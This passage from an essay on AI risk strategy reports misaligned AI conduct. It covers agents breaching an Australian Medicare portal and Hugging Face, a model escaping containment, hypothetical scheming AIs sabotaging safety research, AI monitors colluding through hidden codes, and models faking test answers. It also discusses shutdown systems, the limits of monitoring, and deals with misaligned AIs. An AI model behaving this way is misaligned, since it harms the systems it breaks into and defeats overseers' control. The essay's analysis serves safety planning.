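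The case rests on several uncertain assumptions, including evidential decision theory, a very large universe, and a strong enough connection between our choices and those of distant strangers. Acting on it also requires some idea of what those strangers value, and nobody has direct evidence about that. It is reasonable for a few people to work out whether the argument holds, but it would be a mistake to let it override plans that depend on fewer assumptions.

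### Does the same skill help with threats and collusion?

An AI that is good at cooperating could also be useful to a cartel or a blackmailer. To bargain, an agent has to learn what the other party values, and it can use that knowledge to choose what to threaten. Hammond and colleagues note that hackers could extort more money if they could guarantee to restore a victim's files after payment. Collusion is a particular concern for AI safety because many plans for controlling advanced AI use one system to monitor another.

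Dafoe and colleagues accept that these dangers are real but suggest that large, widely shared improvements in cooperation would do more good than harm. One reason they give is that gains in coercion tend to cancel out. If two chess players both take lessons, neither wins more often against the other, but two business partners who get better at cooperating can both profit. They also argue that larger cooperative groups have historically outdone smaller, predatory ones.

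The chess comparison works best for threats that merely move wealth from one person to another. For destructive threats, Dafoe and colleagues appeal to deterrence and observe that nuclear-armed states have been cautious with each other. That is somewhat reassuring, but those states have also come close to nuclear war. The argument also depends on the skills being widely shared. A company that had the best AI negotiator for a year might extract a great deal from its customers and rivals before they caught up. And some of history's larger groups grew by conquest, so their success can't clearly be credited to cooperation.

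A better reply is that people can choose which skills to develop first. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs is harder to use for blackmail than a device that lets one party commit on its own. Reputation systems and tamper-proof records help honest agents more than dishonest ones. A monitor can also paraphrase the messages AI systems send each other to break up hidden codes, though Hammond and colleagues warn that watermarks, which are similar to such codes, survive paraphrasing surprisingly well.

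Safe Pareto improvements do well by this standard because they reduce the damage from a threat without making it more likely to succeed. But a blackmailer who knows that nobody will get hurt may be more willing to make threats, and the victim of a successful threat still loses whatever he hands over.

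## What should be planned for an AI emergency or a slowdown?

Safe Pareto improvements work only if the parties adopt them before a threat arrives. Plans for an AI emergency also have to be made in advance, because officials in a crisis may have hours to settle questions that would normally take months. Contingency planning means deciding beforehand what counts as an emergency, whom to tell, who may act and what they may do.

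Prevention makes an AI emergency less likely, and a contingency plan limits the damage if one happens. If an emergency has a 10% chance of happening and would do 100 units of damage, the expected damage is 10 units, and halving either the chance or the damage reduces it by 5. If safeguards have already cut the chance to 1%, a plan that halves the damage reduces expected damage by only 0.5 units. Contingency planning is therefore most valuable to people who doubt that prevention will work.

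Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for managing incidents in which an AI system begins operating outside human control, and finds very little work on what to do once that happens. Much of the advice on emergencies is partly about prevention. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend stronger safety cultures and systems that are secure by design, both of which would mostly prevent incidents.

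Governments have begun to plan, but slowly. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) drew lessons for the US government from counter-terrorism and pandemic preparedness, where experts prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take or when. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the US government's AI Action Plan was still a high-level blueprint and left open questions about who had the authority to carry it out. In China, a national technical committee drafted an emergency response guide for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

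### Who may do what

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treat loss of control as a matter of degree. A plan can likewise set levels of severity, with stronger powers at each higher level. This table is only an illustration.

| What has happened | Whom to tell | Who may act | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent exceeds its instructions inside the company | The safety team, within minutes | Any engineer on duty | Stop that job |
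| An agent breaks into someone else's systems | The victim and the national cyber agency, within a day | The company's head of safety | Stop every copy of the model |
| Nobody can confirm that the agent has stopped | The head of government and affected countries, within an hour | A named minister | Order data centres to shut the model down, for up to a week |

If the last row named only "the government", officials might spend the first day working out which of them was responsible. At the lowest level, someone junior should have the power to act, because an engineer who has to wake an executive before stopping a single job will sometimes wait until morning.

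### How Australia found out

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

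| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team documents the breach (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare (10 September) | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia notices the email | About 36 hours |
| The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | Nine days after the email |

About 83 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia, and the other nine passed within the government. A duty to report within three days of discovery would have saved at least 26 days. Detecting the breach took longer than reporting it after discovery, because OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs.

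OpenAI sent its report, which described a "security vulnerability", to an address meant for security tips from the public. The company later conceded that it had bungled its response (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the timing and method of the first disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting deadlines for AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour.

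The government also had a problem with escalation. PM&C found that government procedures were well designed and tested for malicious hacking, but not for recognising a new kind of incident. Staff weren't sure whether this incident was new, so the government was slow to consider its implications beyond cybersecurity. The breach did little damage, so it looked like a routine flaw to fix. If staff had been required to escalate any case of an AI breaking into a government system on its own, however little harm it did, the Prime Minister's office could have heard about the breach on the day Services Australia read the email.

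### Stopping the model

OpenAI noticed a later incident much faster. On 20 September, a research model got online from a training environment that should have kept it offline. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) notes that US lawmakers were already pushing for AI "kill switches".

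OpenAI then introduced a central system for halting its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops output if the system itself goes down, so a fault should interrupt a model unnecessarily rather than leave it running. With this system, the September run could have ended after about 19 minutes if whoever acknowledged the alert had immediately decided to stop it.

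That proviso matters because the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. If the harm from an incident doubled every half hour, a delay of two and a half hours would multiply it by 32. The system also covers only OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so it could not stop a stolen copy of a model running elsewhere.

### Telling other countries, and recovering

Australia is an ally of the United States, and the breach did little damage. If an American company's AI broke into a Chinese ministry, officials there might think the US government had attacked them, and an email to a public inbox 83 days later would be useless. Governments could agree in advance on contacts, deadlines and what evidence to share. Agreeing on evidence would be the hardest, because a government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway AI, and the records that would prove a government innocent might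 reveal commercial or military secrets.

Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. An agreement to report accidents would require much less of them, because neither would have to give up any AI. Companies and friendly governments can develop the reporting procedures first. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offers to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such incidents.

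Recovery includes repairing the damage, finding the cause and deciding when the AI may run again. After the September incident, OpenAI chose not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies rely on would be much harder, so these organizations need a way to work without it for a while.

Australia plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The penalties need careful design, because heavy penalties for every reported breach give a company a reason not to look for breaches. Suppose a reported breach costs a company $10 million, and outsiders would discover one in ten of those it hid. A hidden breach would then have to cost the company more than $100 million when discovered, or hiding breaches would be cheaper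 on average than reporting them.

### What could trigger a slowdown?

OpenAI paused some of its AI work twice in 2026. In August, after its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it suspended some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety. In September, it paused training, evaluation and any use of its most capable models with tools.

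The August pause had a fixed length, but in September OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. It resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A condition is better than a fixed length because nobody knows beforehand how long repairs will take. But OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the condition, at a time when every day of delay was costly. Approval from an outside evaluator would be more convincing.

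Both pauses followed incidents. An incident is a clear trigger, but it comes after something has gone wrong, and the first serious one might do too much harm. Developers could act earlier by agreeing to stop when AI reaches certain capability limits (the idea Kaplan responded to) or does half of machine-learning researchers' work, but those triggers depend on disputed measurements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggests requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Training would stop unless the developer could justify continuing.

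Delaying a release is a weaker measure. In late September OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A delay protects the public from a faulty product, but the agents in the June and September incidents were internal, so it would not have prevented either incident.

The length of a slowdown should depend on what people will do with the time. Eleven days may be enough to repair and test a shutdown system. Passing a law, training inspectors or negotiating with another country takes months or years. If a slowdown is meant to help governments catch up, they need to draft the laws and choose the negotiators before it begins, or they will spend much of it preparing.

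### Could rivals simply overtake?

The usual objection to a slowdown is that whoever slows down loses the race. While he was President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks said that a clampdown by US states could make America "lose the AI race" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune reported that he later attacked efforts to slow AI for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth".

The larger a developer's lead, the more it can slow down without falling behind. A developer six months ahead could take about 16 pauses of eleven days before a rival working at full speed caught up, while one a month ahead could take two. Permanent safeguards reduce a lead more gradually. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes one example. Even if such a safeguard slowed the leader's progress by a fifth, a six-month lead would last 30 months. These figures assume that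 the rival neither speeds up nor copies the leader's work.

Companies with small leads would rather slow down together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman told his staff in September that he was open to coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement might be difficult. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its own safeguards held. A developer that sincerely believes this may not change its mind after a rival's incident.

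Competition law makes coordination harder still. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for Amodei's call for a slowdown helped to trigger a lawsuit. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers were accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of an illegal agreement among competitors. Companies that each obey the same government rule are much less exposed to this charge than companies that make a pact. Staff at AI companies have asked governments in an open letter to "pace" frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues responded in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* with steps they think governments are unlikely to regret.

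A government rule does not bind foreign companies, so the race between countries remains. Avi Parrack argued in 2026 that the United States could slow down at acceptable risk. In November he discussed American dominance in rocket launches with Tom Davidson on a Forethought podcast. That dominance could make a slowdown less risky, because if rivals need many years to match it, they could catch up in AI and still be unable to use that AI to control space. The launch advantage would not protect the United States against a rival that used better AI for hacking or drones at home, and a government that felt secure might choose to race anyway.

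### False alarms, drills and emergency powers

Serious incidents are rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose a company monitors a billion runs, of which 100 are real incidents. A monitor that catches 95% of the incidents and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless runs will raise 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take eight people a year.

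Stopping a single job may still be worthwhile on such weak evidence. If an unnecessary stop wastes $1,000 and a real incident would cost $10 million, stopping makes sense whenever the chance of a real incident is above 0.01%, and here it is nearly 0.1%. A pause in all training might waste $100 million. Even if it could avert $10 billion in damage, it would make sense only if the chance of a real incident were above 1%, about ten times what one alarm implies. Automatic halts therefore suit single jobs, but people need to confirm the danger before a wider pause. Staff also learn to ignore alarms that are often false.

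People have seldom tested these plans. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a "robot insurgency". Such exercises can reveal confusion about who is in charge, but not whether a shutdown system works. OpenAI had an automatic shutdown system in September, and it failed when the company needed it. Even 20 successful drills in a row would be weak reassurance, since a system that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing them all. Drills also need to include unfamiliar incidents, like those that Australia's well-tested procedures were unsuited to handle.

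A leader could also declare an AI emergency to silence critics or take over a company's models. The safest emergency power therefore lets a minister order a model shut down but not put it to new uses. A minister could still use that power to shut down an AI that the opposition or the press relied on. The power should expire within days unless a legislature renews it, and the minister should have to give a court the evidence for using it.

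## Can AI that is already misaligned be made less harmful?

Backup plans are for when a misaligned AI exists but is still too weak to take over, and for when it has already copied itself to computers that nobody can find, so an order to shut it down achieves little. Some plans try to give AI traits that would make it less dangerous even with the wrong goals. Others offer it an alternative that it would prefer to rebelling.

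Backup plans are most valuable when they prevent outcomes worse than extinction. Suppose people have a 70% chance of keeping control of AI, and futures in which they lose control are worth 0 on average. If work on a trait of AI systems has a 5% chance of changing the AI that takes over, and the change would raise the value of the future to 0.1, the work adds 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0015 in expected value. If futures under human control are worth 0.5, raising the chance of control by 0.3 percentage points would add as much. But if the trait would prevent a future worth −1, the work adds 0.015, as much as raising the chance of control by three percentage points.

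They also depend on some traits, such as a lack of spite, being easier to produce than alignment. In his project list for Forethought, Finnveden adds that simple traits may appear often with some training methods, whereas nothing as complex as human values would appear without a deliberate search. Developers could train several models under different conditions, test them, and deploy the best. Finnveden thinks a trait found this way is somewhat more likely to persist in unfamiliar situations than one added by fine-tuning, which may fix only the cases developers can test. But he calls this a "hail-mary effort", because the models might work out what the tests are for and fake the right answers.

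### Less spite and fewer demands

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as a preference for frustrating others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Suppose an agreement would give an AI 3 units and people 10. A selfish AI would accept, but an AI that subtracts half of people's gains from its own would value the agreement at 3 − 5 = −2 and refuse. It would even give up 1 unit to destroy 10 of theirs, since −1 + 5 = 4.

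Finnveden suspects that AI is more likely to become spiteful if it trains only on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained only on these games with models that also play cooperative ones. They would have to distinguish spite from a willingness to retaliate, which can deter cheating.

Traits may also occur together. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as parts of "personas", or sets of correlated traits. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes a shift from measuring the traits that make s-risks more likely to steering how they emerge. One reader of Macé and colleagues' post pointed out that dark traits cluster strongly in humans and might do so in AI. If so, training against one trait could weaken the others, but rewarding one bad habit could strengthen them all. Forethought's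 *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code also became deceptive and gave malicious advice.

A less obvious target is fussiness, which Chi Nguyen describes as roughly how hard an agent's preferences are to satisfy. An AI that would be content with one galaxy is less fussy than one that wants them all. But if an AI cares only about its immediate surroundings, a distant civilisation can do little to harm it and also has almost nothing to offer it in trade. Nick Bostrom's alternative is an AI that cares about the whole universe but wants something that others can supply using very few resources. Nguyen also reports that several people think it very important for an AI to have something to lose, though nobody has defined this precisely. An AI that already has part of what it wants would risk losing it by starting a conflict.

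### Near misses

Moving an AI's goals closer to human ones can make the outcome worse. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no use for people and would probably leave none alive. An AI that wants as many living people as possible, but doesn't care how they feel, might keep trillions of them in misery. A goal like this, which is almost right but leads to a worse outcome than a random goal would, is called a near miss.

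A small error can have the same effect. In 2019, OpenAI researchers training GPT-2 accidentally reversed the sign of its reward. The model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that they had told human raters to mark down.

Suppose extra alignment work changes the outcome in ten of a hundred possible worlds, and those ten would otherwise have ended with an indifferent AI and a value of 0. Four become good futures worth 1 and six become near misses. If a near miss is worth −0.5, the work raises expected value by 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01. If it is worth −1, the work lowers expected value by 0.02. These proportions are invented, and nobody has good evidence about the real ones, so near misses are a weak reason to oppose alignment research. They are a better reason to look for errors that could reverse an AI's goal. An idea related to surrogate goals might help. If an AI's goal ranked some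 harmless pattern of atoms as the worst outcome, reversing the goal would lead the AI to fill space with that pattern instead of with suffering.

### Paying an AI to admit that it is misaligned

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical AI, CoCo-Q, that automates software engineering at a leading company in March 2028. CoCo-Q would like to take over but knows it would fail, so it mostly does its job and sabotages safety research when it can, without being caught. In December the company deploys a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned, and this eventually leads to a takeover. If the company had paid CoCo-Q to demonstrate its misalignment, it might never have deployed CoCo-R.

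CoCo-Q has few good alternatives to a deal. It could help its successor take over, but the successor would probably have different goals and no reason to share. Suppose CoCo-R has a 30% chance of taking over and, if it does, a 3% chance of pursuing CoCo-Q's goals. If CoCo-Q waits, it can expect 30% × 3% = 0.9% of future resources. Suppose also that its help would reduce the chance of a takeover to 10%, and people offer it 5% of future resources in return. Even if it thinks they have only a 50% chance of keeping their word, the offer is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 5% = 2.25% to it. If people do keep their word, they can expect 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% of future resources, up from 70%. Both sides gain, even if neither is averse to risk.

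In return, the AI could report security holes, stop its sabotage, or reveal the signals that AI monitors use to collude. A commenter on the proposal suggested paying the AI something for admitting that it is misaligned and more for compelling evidence, because an admission alone would not convince sceptics.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* thought people would take a failed takeover attempt much more seriously than complicated evidence from a deal in a laboratory. The critic also expected companies to avoid deploying an openly misaligned model and to keep adjusting it until it stopped accepting deals. Such adjustments could be worse than never offering a deal, because they might only teach the model to hide its misalignment. A company that wants honest answers from a model should promise not to train on them.

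### Why would the AI believe the offer?

An AI has good reasons to doubt such offers. The company controls almost everything the AI sees, and researchers often invent scenarios to test it. If only one offer in a hundred is real and the AI can't tell which, it should give each a 1% chance. Negotiating is also riskier for the AI than for the company, because the company will remember anything the AI reveals, while the AI will by default forget the conversation.

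An honesty policy can help by stating when a company will not lie to its AI. Thornley and MacAskill suggest reserving particular channels for genuine offers, recording commitments in public documents that are hard to fake, and building a track record of paying. Companies can start making small payments now, before they need an AI to believe a large promise.

The AI is also not a legal person, so it can't sue a company that breaks a contract. Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the interests of misaligned AIs, without breaking the law or endangering humanity. A company would donate money for the benefit of a particular AI, and the trustees could make contracts on the AI's behalf. The AI would then mainly have to trust the foundation. The independent broker that Forethought has suggested could play a similar role, and a broker that served several companies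 would have a reputation to protect.

Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. This suits work that is hard to judge today, such as alignment research, because better tools for reading an AI's motives may exist later. It also gives the AI a stake in people staying in control. But the AI has to believe that the foundation, the money and the promise will all survive enormous upheaval. Pan (2026), in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, would prioritize deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. Reporting a security hole suits such a deal because engineers can confirm the hole the same day.

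One practical problem is that an AI that agrees to a deal in one conversation has to know about it in all the others. Redwood Research thinks the best method is probably to train it on documents describing the deal. But researchers use much the same method to plant false beliefs in AI, and a capable AI may know that and doubt that the deal is real.

### Would legal rights make peace more attractive?

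Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that unless AI has the right to make contracts and own property, people and a capable misaligned AI each have a reason to strike first. Thornley and MacAskill cite the paper among proposals to grant AI these rights. The table illustrates the argument, with the value to people listed first.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
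|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one over restaurant tables. For people, attacking might mean shutting the AI down or retraining it. If the AI can own property and enforce contracts, the two sides can trade while they are at peace. If trade is worth another 3 to each, peace yields 6 for each side, while attacking a peaceful partner still yields only 4. Salib and Goldstein prefer these rights to a bare promise not to harm the AI because every trade benefits both sides, giving each a reason to continue.

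Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side needs some confidence in the other. The argument also weakens as AI comes to need people less. If trade added only 0.5 for the AI, peace would be worth 3.5 to it and attack 4. And an AI that can own property may end up owning most of it, which would bring about gradual disempowerment by contract. A narrower right to enforce payment under specific deals would provide much of the credibility with less of this danger. (Whether AI deserves rights for its own sake is a separate moral question.)

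### Small payments to a cautious AI

A risk-averse AI would accept a much smaller offer in a deal, and the faster its returns diminish, the smaller the offer can be. Suppose a rebellion has a 30% chance of winning everything and otherwise yields nothing, while developers offer 1% of everything for certain. A risk-neutral AI would rebel. But an AI with utility *u*(*x*) = *x*^0.1, where *x* is its share of everything, would accept the offer, because it values rebellion at 0.3 and the offer at 0.01^0.1 ≈ 0.63. It would accept any share above 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%.

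Even 0.0006% of all the reachable galaxies is an enormous payment, and with this utility function the minimum grows in proportion to the prize. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend a function with an upper limit, known as constant absolute risk aversion. Their running example is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. No amount of wealth is worth more than 1, and $394 is already worth 0.98. The table shows the smallest payment such an AI would accept instead of the rebellion above, assuming it starts with nothing.

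| AI's confidence that people will pay | Smallest payment it would accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | $36 |
| 51% | $89 |
| 31% | $343 |
| 30% or less | No payment is enough |

The AI's confidence that it will be paid matters far more than the amount. This also protects against bribery. If the AI thinks a rival is less likely to pay than its developers are, the rival may be unable to outbid them even by offering the universe. Thornley and MacAskill consider a harder case, in which the AI has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully and is 51% confident of being paid. Its price is then about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day. They recommend paying many times that to leave a margin for error, and paying every running copy.

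An AI that dislikes risk much more than this would be too cautious to cooperate, because it would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. Too little caution is less of a problem. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would want $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for superhuman labour.

This kind of risk aversion has two other advantages: the AI does not become more willing to take risks as it gets richer, and trainers can work out the right choice in any gamble without knowing what it already owns. The AI can also still be useful. Suppose a task would reduce its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe to do the task properly, while the risk-averse one would require about $2.

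Paying an AI works less well when nobody can check its work. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Mallen, 2026) compares an AI that wants rewards to a hungry dog, which obeys a trainer who controls the food but is less helpful when out of sight or near spilled food. On tasks that people can't follow, it may be better to satisfy such an AI's cheap wants in advance. Thornley and MacAskill would instead use audits, AI critics and delayed payment. These help only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for good work than to get away with bad work or rebel successfully.

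An EA Forum commenter raised the more basic objection that if people can give a superintelligent AI an attitude to risk, they should also be able to give it good goals. Thornley and MacAskill answer that risk aversion is a much broader target, because an AI could want paperclips, staples or almost anything else and still be cautious about resources. It is also easier to reward correctly, since anyone can calculate which of two gambles a cautious agent should choose, but it is hard to judge whether an AI followed instructions while writing a million lines of code.

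### Do trained traits last?

Some caution may come from ordinary safety training. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be helpful, honest and harmless made them more averse to risk. The caution persisted when prompts discouraged it. But the models were making economic decisions, which are very different from deciding whether to try to take over.

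In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to astronomically large ones. Before training, the open model Qwen3-8B chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", in 2% of the largest gambles. After training on worked examples, it did so about 70% of the time. Two other methods reached 52% and 39%. This is impressive given that the test gambles were up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than the training ones, but a model that cooperates 70% of the time has less than a 3% chance of cooperating on all of ten independent occasions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's risk aversion is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

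Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained a model by describing a character instead of demonstrating choices. They gave one copy of the model statements such as "I am risk-averse", then trained a second copy, which never saw the statements, to respond as the first would. Statements about what kind of agent the model is worked better than rules about what to do in particular situations.

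They also changed the form of the test, for example by replacing numerical odds with words or having the model act through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked gambles. The 90% and 95% are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of twelve versions of each model. On the two Gemma models, training on gambles did at least as well as character training. One of the Gemma models became so cautious that it turned down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

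All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which Dhoot and colleagues treat as a side effect that needs study. It could be a serious problem for deals, because an AI that prefers immediate rewards will care less about money in escrow.

A trait also has to survive later training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught a model about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships, using 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents. They then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it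 still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

This result is worrying for backup plans. A company might train an AI to be cautious, then spend months rewarding it for making money, and find that it still describes itself as cautious even if it no longer acts that way. Thornley and MacAskill are encouraged by a study in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously, but a trait that an AI learns quickly may also disappear quickly. Bad traits may be just as fragile. When Baines and colleagues started with a profit-seeking model, the same small number of contrary examples cut its profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. They warn that their methods may differ from those of leading companies.

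None of these experiments involved an AI that understood its situation and wanted to deceive its trainers. An AI that already had large ambitions could choose the cautious option throughout training, then abandon it once it had a real chance of taking over. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil caution before AI is capable of such a plan. They accept that even a cautious AI would rebel if it were nearly certain to win, because no promise of payment could be as reliable. Deals are therefore mainly a way to get help from weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. If that help does not lead to better alignment, an AI that accepted payment for years might rebel as soon as its chances improved.

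### Would payment reward threats?

Paying an AI because it might rebel could teach other AIs that looking dangerous earns money. Redwood Research suggests paying only AIs that really are scheming and able to help. This avoids paying harmless models for nothing, but it also gives them a reason to pretend to be scheming. A well-meaning AI, for example, might confess falsely to earn money for a good cause.

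A flat wage avoids this problem because the AI gets the same amount whether or not it seems threatening. Bonuses for revealing misalignment are harder to design. If a company pays for each security hole an AI reports, the AI could create holes to report. The company could pay only for holes that existed before the AI had access to the code, and have a different AI check the dates.

### Does planning for failure weaken prevention?

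A backup plan might also make developers careless. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a takeover that would do 100 units of damage. A plan that reduces the damage to 80 units lowers the expected damage from 10 to 8. But if developers take more risks because of the plan, and the chance of a takeover rises above 12.5%, the expected damage is higher than it would have been without the plan.

Some of these plans are more likely than others to make companies reckless. Reducing spite is unlikely to, because a company's leaders would still lose control of their company and everything else if a misaligned AI took over. A deal that exposes a misaligned model gives them a reason to slow down. Risk aversion is the most worrying case, because a company might deploy a model it suspects is misaligned, believing that a small wage will keep it loyal. The best results on astronomical stakes are around 70%,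 so no company should treat risk aversion as a reason to deploy a model it would otherwise hold back.

Backup plans also compete with alignment for researchers, though some of the work serves both. Finnveden points out that studying how training shapes an AI's personality might reveal ways to make it corrigible. He thinks the ability to influence other traits too makes this research perhaps three times as exciting, rather than a hundred times.

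## Does widening moral concern do more good than alignment work?

Moral circle expansion means widening the set of beings whose interests people and institutions take into account. Unlike backup plans, which matter if alignment fails, it matters mostly if alignment succeeds, because the people who control aligned AI may care little about most of the beings their decisions affect. Today it might mean passing stricter laws on chicken farming, and later it might mean protecting digital minds, which are computer-based systems that may have experiences or interests that matter morally.

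### Anthis's argument

In 2018 Jacy Reese Anthis, co-founder of the Sentience Institute, a think tank, argued that people trying to improve the far future should tentatively put moral circle expansion ahead of alignment. He reasoned that aligned AI gets its values from people. An AI designed to satisfy human preferences, for example, will protect pigs only as far as people want them protected.

Those values may exclude many sentient beings (those that can have good or bad experiences). Anthis thought there was a significant chance, very roughly 5–30%, that the moral circle would never include all of them. He did not expect factory farms to last into the far future, because they are inefficient. He worried more about minds such as a program that mines asteroids, which might suffer but have no face to show it. Powerful people have long used weaker beings for labour, experiments and entertainment,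 and he saw little reason for that to stop.

Anthis also thought that hardly anyone was working to widen moral concern for the sake of the far future. He knew of one organisation with that aim, his own, while several worked on alignment. He expected the gap to last because people have a selfish reason to fund alignment. But the size of the gap depends on which organisations you count. One group of leading farm animal charities had a combined budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, slightly more than the estimated $6.6 million that went to alignment that year.

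Much of the case depends on the further claim that the future may be worth close to nothing on average, because terrible futures could cancel out good ones. Suppose people have a 70% chance of keeping control of AI, and losing control leads to a future worth 0. If they keep control, a future with wide moral concern is worth 1. The table shows how much value one percentage point of progress on each problem would add.

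| Value of a future with narrow concern | Chance that concern stays narrow | One point more chance of keeping control | One point less chance of narrow concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| −1 | 20% | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| −1 | 50% | 0 | 0.014 |

If narrow concern merely wastes the future, the two kinds of work are about equally valuable per point. If narrow concern leads to a future as bad as the best future is good, widening concern is worth more than twice as much per point. If that bad future is as likely as a good one, helping people keep control achieves nothing on average. The table doesn't show how hard each point is to gain. Anthis guessed that technical research is a little easier than changing society, and he considered this the best argument for working on alignment.

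### Which beings should come first?

In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) compare the groups that people now largely ignore. There are more than 100 billion domestic animals, mostly chickens and fish. There may be trillions of wild birds and mammals, and over a quintillion insects and other tiny animals, many of which starve or die of disease. Artificial minds could eventually outnumber them all.

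Anthis and his co-author suggest starting at the present edge of the moral circle, though numbers alone would favour starting with insects or digital minds. They think concern for farmed animals may be the "gateway" to concern for very different beings later. In 2018 Anthis had favoured farmed animals because farming, like the future he fears, involves vast numbers of sentient beings that most of society ignores, and because the movement to help farmed animals was already gaining ground. He and his colleagues had considered focusing the Sentience Institute on digital minds, but a new charity with that focus would have struggled to get much attention.

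A campaign can change what people say without changing what they do. Anthis and Paez report that around 87% of US adults think farmed animals feel pain about as much as humans do. Yet around 99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5–6% since 1999. Wide sympathy for digital minds in surveys would therefore be weak evidence that people will treat them well.

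Persuading everyone may also be unnecessary. One critic of the 2018 argument pointed out that if the aim is to make AI developers care about animals, a petting zoo at DeepMind might do more than abolishing factory farming. Anthis thought such a direct approach would seem adversarial and provoke a backlash, though the 2021 paper recommends ensuring that whoever shapes advanced AI considers all sentient beings.

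### What do people think about AI minds?

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They asked when AI would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view.

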